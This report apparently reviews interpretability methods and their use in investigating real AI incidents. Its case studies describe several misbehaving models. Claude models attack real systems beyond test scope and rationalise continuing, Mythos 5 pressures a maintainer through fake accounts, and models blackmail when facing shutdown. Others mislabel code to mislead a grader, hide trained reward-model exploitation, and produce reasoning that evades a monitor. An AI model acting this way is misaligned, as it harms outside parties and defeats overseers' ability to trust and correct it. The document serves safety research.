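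Defenders also point out that different methods often agree. For the misreported tool result, the sparse autoencoder features, the attribution graph, the activation oracle, the NLA and the sampled user replies were all consistent with the same account. But this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because four of the methods read activations from the same model, and researchers interpreted their outputs knowing what the others had found. An intervention adds stronger evidence because its result can contradict the account. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of suppressing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They give most weight to effects on the model's output, because their procedure guarantees that some of the effects on internal features will agree with the graph.

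Outsiders can now check much of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such graphs, several groups have since built their own versions and reproduced many of the original findings. These replications support the method in general, but to support a claim about one stored response, an evaluator still has to intervene in a replay of that response. The evaluator should report the contrast prompt, the score before and after the intervention, and the result of each control alongside the percentage.

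## What can one response show when the model could have answered differently?

A patch can show that an internal state raised the probability of "pantry", but the record contains only the word. At any temperature above zero, software picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. The stored response is therefore one of many that the model could have given to the same prompt.

An evaluator therefore has to ask both why these tokens were likely and why sampling produced them this time. Suppose that in one recorded response, a model answered "bucket" when asked where Noah will look. The evaluator runs the item 1,000 more times and gets "bucket" in 30% of the runs and "pantry" in the rest. When the evaluator adds to one sentence of the story that Noah does not see what happens after he leaves, the share of "bucket" rises to 60%.

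Internal measurements can help explain the rise. For example, patching might show that the new wording strengthens the output of heads that carry Noah's belief. But these measurements cannot explain why the stored run was one of the 30%. If the model answers in a single word, its activations before that word are the same whether it answers "bucket" or "pantry". The runs differ only in a random number that the software generates outside the model.

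Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "bucket" if the number is below the probability of that word. A draw of 0.2 gives "bucket" for both versions of the story, and a draw of 0.8 gives "pantry" for both. The new wording changes the answer only for draws between 0.3 and 0.6, so half of the "bucket" answers to the edited story would have occurred without the edit. More generally, if some feature of the prompt raises the probability of an answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the share of those answers that depended on the feature is at least

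$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{0.6} = 50\% .$$

The share can be higher if the software matches random numbers to tokens in another way. So even an evaluator who knew both probabilities exactly might be able to say only that there is at least a 50% chance the wording made the difference in a given run.

In a longer response, the model picks each token partly by chance, and that token becomes input for the next. If the chain of thought happens to begin "Noah was gone by then", the probability of "bucket" might rise from 30% to 95%. A snapshot from just before the answer would show a model that was almost certain to write "bucket". It could help explain that last step, but it would miss the earlier random choice that largely settled the outcome.

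### Resampling from a point in the transcript

Resampling can locate such a draw. The evaluator keeps the transcript up to some point, has the model write many new continuations from there, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Repeating this with the next sentence of the transcript included shows how much that sentence changed the odds. The method requires no internal measurements, but it needs enough continuations to tell a real difference from chance. With 100 continuations for each version of Noah's story, the difference between 30% and 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With ten for each, it is about 21 points, and the difference could easily be chance.

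Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model made by DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. Because the model often wrote nearly the same thing again, they counted only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a model that measures the similarity of sentences. The importance of the sentence is then

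$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and about 0.18 for a change from 30% to 60%.

Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered most on average. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less, probably because the model would have done the same calculations anyway once it had chosen a plan.

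In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell. At sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, misses this turning point because the model has not yet done the conversion.

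Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether attention could identify the important sentences. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences tended to have larger effects in the resampling test, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. When the researchers blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later ones, the correlation with the resampling results was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations are still too weak for an evaluator to substitute attention for resampling when explaining one response.

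### Editing the text before resampling

A model can restate an idea after an evaluator has removed it. If the new continuation skips "Noah was gone by then" but includes "Noah could not have seen this" two sentences later, the answer may stay the same even though the idea mattered. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. The number of attempts this takes is called the removed sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

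They applied this to a well-known test in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 responses that led to blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. Removing these sentences took about one to four attempts and changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would be a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

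The result is good evidence that stating the motive did little to produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence about the motive itself. The prompt still described the shutdown after the sentence was removed, so the model could have represented the threat and acted on it without writing about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their text-based measures could miss such a state. Researchers could also test the model's internals, for example by steering against a representation of the threat and counting how often the model resorts to blackmail.

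An evaluator can also insert a sentence instead of removing one. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences taken from other responses had only slightly more effect. They then generated many possible next sentences from the model and selected those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Handwritten text may be so unlike the model's own that the model ignores or corrects it. But a sentence the model wrote may contain more than the intended meaning. For example, "I'm not sure about this, so I should write to the board instead" expresses doubt but also adopts another plan.

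Some influences can't be removed by deleting a single sentence. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Macar and colleagues selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and resampled 100 times from each point. The share of responses giving the suggested answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. Across all the responses, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The hint seems to have shifted many small choices, including whether to reconsider, so an evaluator looking for the one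 sentence where the reasoning went wrong might not find it.

A similar study of job applications shows why a bias can be clear from decision rates but not from any one decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés, each under different names, and collected 500 chains of thought for each version. On average, the presence or absence of particular kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between a Black woman's name and a white man's, though the result was statistically significant for only five résumés. One of these sentences might describe the applicant as overqualified. The model could write that about any applicant, so a single rejection would not show whether the name had made that sentence more likely.

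### Holding the rest of the response fixed

Resampling explains a distribution of responses, and at 100 continuations per sentence it takes a lot of compute. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method that takes less compute and explains a single stored response. Their tool, AttriCoT, removes one sentence at a time from the prompt or response and runs the model on the remaining text. It records how much less probable each later sentence becomes, then fits a linear model to these changes. A prompt and response with 150 sentences in total need about 150 forward passes, and the model generates no new text.

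Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the sentences that each method ranked as most important and measuring how far the log probability of a later sentence fell. On school mathematics problems with the same DeepSeek model, AttriCoT scored 217, a masking method from *Thought Anchors* scored 182, the best method that asked a language model to rank the sentences scored 154, and the best method based on attention weights scored 111. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Wei and colleagues also did not compare their rankings with those from resampling.

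The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If an evaluator removes sentence 13 from the base-16 problem but keeps the conversion that followed, the answer "19" will probably remain very likely. Yet resampling shows that this sentence changed the course of the response. The table summarises what each procedure measures.

| Procedure | What happens to the later text | What the result measures |
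|---|---|---|
| Resample from a point | The model writes it again | How likely the outcome was, given the text so far |
| Replace a sentence, then resample | The model writes it again | The sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences |
| Replace a sentence and reject continuations that restate it | The model writes it again without the idea | The effect of the idea |
| Remove a sentence and replay the rest | It stays the same | How much the sentence supported the exact words that followed |

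For an agent that uses tools, the evaluator must also restore the files and the rest of the agent's environment to their earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this to test diagnoses of failed runs. It replaces one action, lets the agent continue from there several times, and reports how often the agent succeeds.

### The odd-number experiment

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined an internal measurement with repeated sampling. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. With no system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. They then added a system prompt containing only a line of code that defined a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. With this prompt, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

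The probability of an even number was about zero without the system prompt, so the formula above gives a share close to 100%. Nearly every even answer therefore depended on that line of code, which is a strong claim to be able to make about a single answer. The comparison doesn't explain why the model gave 42 rather than 68, which may be partly due to chance.

It is less clear whether the line led the model to represent a reward or simply to treat the mention of even numbers as an instruction. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented a reward for even numbers and a possible alignment test, and had not yet selected odd or even. To test this, the researchers chose a token where the descriptions mentioned the reward strongly, the bracket that closes the tag around the code. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that token and steered the model there as in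 the rhyme experiment, using the average of the five resulting vectors. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

Steering this way produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and the model still always replied with a number. In a separate test, a larger stated reward made even answers more common. This is some evidence that the model responded to the reward and not just to the word "even" or its equivalent in code. A useful control would be a system prompt with the same formula under a neutral name.

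However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and with rounding. It apparently failed to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, which the researchers attribute to sampling settings. They describe the experiment as a toy setting that does not produce robust behaviour.

The comparison between runs with and without the system prompt still holds for the original setup, but this fragility rules out a general claim that Opus 4.6 gives even numbers when someone offers a reward for them. It also complicates resampling, because the distribution of responses depends on the combination of model, prompt, settings and software. An evaluator who resamples a stored response on another system may be estimating a different distribution from the one that produced it.

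### Average mechanisms and single runs

Responses sampled from the same prompt can reach the same answer by different routes. One response to the base-16 problem might find 19 by converting to decimal, and another by noticing the leading zero. The model's internal route can also differ between prompts, so an average result may not explain a single response.

Suppose researchers patch a head in 100 stories. In 50 stories the patch restores the whole difference between two answers, and in the other 50 it restores nothing. The patch restores 50% on average, but it doesn't restore 50% in any single story. An average can also hide a mechanism that matters only occasionally. If another head adds 3 to the score in two stories and nothing in the other 98, its average effect is 0.06, and researchers would probably leave it out of their account even though it could be the main explanation of those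 two answers.

Several studies suggest that such differences are common. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) had GPT-2 Small choose between singular and plural verbs and identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards a plural verb in another, but the model favoured the singular more.

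In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced circuits for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuits formed clusters that depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and on small changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The attention heads received different kinds of information in different clusters, which suggests that the model identified the right name in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit found on questions about the first entity in a prompt reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

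Still, two circuits can look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that required copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but circuits extracted with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference, because they found one in small models trained to use two separate rules. Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. A circuit failing on another prompt, as in Qwen, is stronger evidence.

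What one response can show also depends on how finely the model is divided into parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. When they treated attention heads and whole feed-forward networks as the parts, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. With individual neurons as the parts, the figure was 3.9%. The larger parts recur partly because they are used across tasks. Removing one task's circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. An evaluator who found the usual heads active in the sweater run would therefore have learned little about how the model solved that item.

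These figures come from one method of scoring the parts. When a second method was used on the same tasks, its circuits shared only 23% of their combined parts with the first method's. That is less than the 56% overlap between the first method's own circuits for different tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing one method's settings, namely how it averaged its scores and replaced activations, left an overlap of only 8.6% with the typical circuit for a number-comparison task.

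To apply an average result to the sweater record, an evaluator should repeat the intervention on that exact prompt, with the same settings, and report the result separately from the average. To generalise from the sweater run, the evaluator needs the intervention to work on both reworded stories and stories with a different structure, because success on near-copies may reflect only a shared pattern of words.

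A circuit that scores very poorly on a single prompt may still be correct for that prompt. Wu and colleagues found that such scores typically arose because the two runs being compared barely differed, which makes any percentage unreliable, not because the circuit lacked important parts.

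## What have internal measurements added to investigations of real transcripts?

When a model causes an incident, investigators have to explain whatever transcript it left, which may run to thousands of steps. Anthropic had to do this in July 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first explained the models' behaviour mostly from what they had written, then revised that explanation in September after running experiments on the transcripts and measuring the models' activations.

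### The July explanation and its revision

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

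Anthropic gave the first account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the model had acted on a false belief. The company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

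By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which it examined in less depth.

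The investigators read the chains of thought, interrupted the transcripts to ask the model questions, resampled from edited transcripts, and applied two tools to the activations. One tool was an NLA. The other, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text.

### Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript

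Most of the evidence against the July explanation came from text. The investigators showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its steps, had not addressed the question in 27%, and had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1%.

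This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. That prompt gave the original model a reason to interpret ambiguous signs as simulated. But the result shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence.

The investigators used resampling to test whether the model's stated view of its surroundings affected its actions. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and made the preceding output look more like the real internet. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted mainly because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, this much added doubt should have changed what it did.

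Unambiguous evidence did change the model's behavior. When a line of output stated outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that the momentum from the model's earlier turns also biased how it interpreted new evidence.

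The model's answers to questions were consistent with this. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. About 180 steps later, around 15% did. Describing a question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate from 13% to 27%, so at least some of the answers depended on the supposed audience as well as on the evidence.

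Mythos 5's chain of thought misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as people. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

### What the activations added

The investigators then looked for signs that the models had represented doubts they did not write down. The table lists the internal measurements in Anthropic's September assessment. In the NLA results on answers, a sign of rationalisation counted as stable if it appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five sampled sets of descriptions.

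| Model | What the investigators examined | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Sentences that called the environment simulated | T-lens | Words such as "probably" had raised scores at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5 | 234 steps that referred to a simulation | NLA | For 44 steps (19%), descriptions indicated that the environment was real |
| Mythos 5 | 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated | NLA | 103 answers (4%) had stable signs of rationalisation |
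| Research model | The chain of thought | NLA | Consistent signs of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real |
| Research model | 210 answers in which it said it would spare real targets but continued the task | NLA | 10 answers (5%) had stable signs of rationalisation |
| Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 | No internal measurements reported | | |

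Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own because NLAs confabulate and single-word scores are hard to interpret. It writes that they only "weakly" suggest a gap between the models' statements and their internal states, but gives them some weight because they agree with the answers to its questions.

The T-lens difference of 3.4 percentage points may reflect doubt about the simulation, but an activation can resemble those that precede "probably" for other reasons. For example, the model may have been uncertain whether its next step would work.

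The NLA descriptions refer to reality more directly, but the word "real" is ambiguous. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA description was that a real checkout page had loaded. This might mean that the model had recognised a genuine website, or only that the page worked. The verbalizer could also have made the judgement itself, from an activation that contained only the contents of the page. It starts as a copy of the model it describes, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool results to be real.

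Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences than a model that rereads the whole transcript, because it receives only one activation. Applying the NLA to transcripts from environments that really were simulated could test this. If its outputs also described those environments as real about 19% of the time, the result for Mythos 5 would be weak evidence of hidden doubt.

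Anthropic points out that the signs of rationalisation may only show the NLA summarising what the model was writing. Some descriptions stated that the model was "building a justification for continuing", and the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. As a control, the investigators examined answers in which the research model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, and they found no reliable sign of rationalisation. But those answers contained no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarised the text would have produced the same result.

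The control group may also have been too small. In 225 answers, the research model said it would not attack real targets, but it then continued the task in all but 15 of them. If those 15 formed the control group and the true rate of signs was the same as in the other answers, 10 in 210, there would be a 48% chance of finding none.

Even if the NLA descriptions are right, they show only that the activations contained information about reality. The investigators could test its influence by suppressing or strengthening it at the relevant tokens and counting how often the model stopped. Their assessment describes edits to the text but not to the activations.

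### Explanations that needed only text

One of the clearest explanations in the assessment concerns Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic reports no internal measurements. The model had written plainly that the company was real. When investigators asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time.

They then edited the transcript to test which of these mattered. In the original, about 69% of continuations interacted with the real system. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed this share (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those continuations only read information. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The behaviour depended much more on whether access appeared to be authorised than on whether the target appeared to be real.

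These results could mean that the model assumed it had permission. They could also mean that it never considered permission until something in the text raised the subject, since its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. Internal measurements might help distinguish these explanations, for example by testing whether the activations before the attack contained any information about permission.

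Resampling also weakened the July case for optimism. When the investigators reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the recorded run was lucky. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the name influenced the decision to stop. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually if each decision was fairly independent of the last, but does not know whether it was.

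In another edit, the investigators changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. The lack of an acceptable way to stop seems to have been an important part of why it had continued before, and examining beliefs about the simulation would not have revealed this.

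Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and models' answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less certain about resampling and internal measurements. For explaining behaviour, this ranking seems to place too much trust in the models' own accounts. The July mistake came from relying on such an account, and the edited transcripts revealed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that resampling can also mislead, because the earlier part of the transcript already contains harmful actions and the model may simply continue the pattern.

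### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings before publishing separate analyses in October.

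*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's analysis, which relies on edited transcripts, direct questions and full chains of thought, none of which require activations. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier context with a summary. The researchers added statements to one of these summaries, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the attack.

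After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. This is strong evidence that information can affect a model's answers without having the same effect on its actions.

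The gap appeared in six of the seven models compared, but its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. An evaluator who asks a model to explain a stored response should therefore expect the wording of the question to affect the answer.

Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the other conclusion, so this pattern supports their hypothesis of motivated reasoning.

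Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle and later stages and found that the model stopped spontaneously in 2% of continuations. With added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%. These figures agree well with the institute's, which also come from rerunning transcripts.

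According to Tech Times UK, the institute warned that the evidence does not establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour or merely justified a strategy the model was already following. Inserting different reasoning and resampling could help settle this. Anthropic did so with the research model in its own incident. The model backed away every time when investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and 14% of the time when they used a neutral opening. Reasoning supplied by an experimenter can therefore control the behaviour, but this does not show that the model's own reasoning did so in the original run.

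The two organisations differ most clearly on why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness partly explains the improvement in Opus 5.5, because its reasoning included more references to possibly being in an alignment test. Anthropic's September assessment had attributed an earlier decline in biased reasoning to changes in training. In a supporting experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises in respecting boundaries had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released version.

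Both explanations could be true. Researchers cannot tell how much each contributes by reading the chain of thought, because a model may represent a situation as a test without saying so. This is one of the questions they most want internal measurements to help answer.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this problem in Claude Opus 4.6. They selected 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses, leaving out tool calls, and used an NLA to describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. The researchers classified a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of them checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97%.

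The measured rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 transcripts in which people at Anthropic had used Claude for coding. Two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rule that one description is enough makes the percentages hard to interpret. If a fraction $q$ of descriptions refer to a test, and each is independent of the others, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

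$$1 - (1 - q)^{50} .$$

One such description in 1,000 gives 5%, and one in 100 gives 39%, so a small change in how often tests appear in the NLA's descriptions can produce a large change in the headline figure. The comparison group is also small. Two transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

The judge also accepted descriptions that may refer only to the format of a question. One description it counted as "awareness" mentioned the conventions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A model can represent a question as resembling MMLU without representing that someone is testing the model.

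The researchers made three changes that should affect the model's expectation of a test, and checked whether the measurement moved with them:

- **Evaluations and ordinary use.** The measured rate was generally higher on evaluations than on transcripts from deployment.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector derived from a prompt that stated the model was undergoing testing raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
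- **Realistic rewriting.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measured rate was the same or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

Together, these results are good evidence that the NLA responds to something related to testing. The steering result is the least surprising, because the researchers added a representation of testing to the activations and the NLA then described it. The other two changes altered the prompts' format as well as their realism, so the NLA could have been responding to the format. None of these experiments tested whether awareness changed a particular answer.

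In the blackmail test, where a model faces a shutdown, the NLA detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it, partly because the 50 random tokens often missed the sentence that mentioned a test. In one transcript, however, the NLA's descriptions included a suspicion that the scenario was "designed to manipulate me", although the written reasoning did not mention a test.

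Sampling was only part of the problem, because the NLA's descriptions also did not mention a test when the researchers read the tokens next to such sentences. A transcript with no sign of awareness is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

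Anthropic has continued to report awareness in newer models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Given the problems with sampling and the choice of rule, evaluators should compare such a figure with one from another study only if both used the same method.

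### Replies in the wrong language

The language-switching case is stronger because the investigators found a cause outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one example, the model answered in Russian after a user mentioned vodka.

The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in that transcript. This suggested that "vodka" had not caused the switch to Russian, though a reader might reasonably have blamed it. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch.

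They then searched the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts, each with a different language, for language names. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to write in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed close to zero. This rules out random mentions of foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, or whichever language it later used.

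This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a Russian user's message, translated into English, with a reply left in Russian. Such examples would have trained the model to detect small clues to the user's original language. The researchers searched the training data and found some.

The data are much better evidence than another reading of the same activations, because they exist independently of the NLA. An investigator might have found the data without the NLA, since a reply in the wrong language already suggests that prompts and replies did not match. But the NLA's descriptions made that general suspicion more specific. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would most directly test whether they caused the switches, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

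The evidence is weaker in a case from the training of Mythos Preview. The instructions prohibited macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true in its script. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead that grader.

The text alone shows the broken instruction and the false label. The NLA adds a plausible motive that the model never stated. An investigator could test that motive by telling the model that no automated grader would read the script and checking whether the false label became less common.

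### Do internal measurements help investigators find more?

Successful cases do not show how often internal measurements help, because researchers are more likely to publish them. A fairer test is to give investigators the same problem with and without the measurements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to please reward models.

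The model had been trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Its developers then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list its odd habits.

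The agent's tools affected the result:

| Access to training data | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Documents from the first stage only | No benefit, since searching the documents already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages | The agent succeeded more often | No reliable improvement |

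In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's descriptions identified the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them to reward models. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. It helped mainly by suggesting what the habits had in common.

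The middle row shows that the value of an internal measurement depends on how well the alternatives work. With only the first-stage documents, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. With all the training data, it did worse because it tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training. The NLA helped there partly by correcting this poor search strategy.

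The source of the NLA's information is also not certain. The researchers made it from a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer had also been trained on the invented study. It could have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and added the connection to reward models from its own training. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their reversed test, where a verbalizer produced invented facts that only it had learned. This hardly matters for the agent, which finds the hidden training either way, but it matters a great deal for an evaluator who gives the description as the reason for the chocolate recipe. Repeating the trial with an NLA made from the unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the connection came from the activation or the verbalizer.

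The scoring may also have favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They tuned the rubric on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then applied it unchanged to every run. The change is reasonable, but it means the trial partly measures whether an agent could cite internal evidence, which only some agents had.

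*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, and its results are less favourable to internal measurements. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that direct questions do not reveal. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, especially those that used another model to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced useful evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not make the agent more successful.

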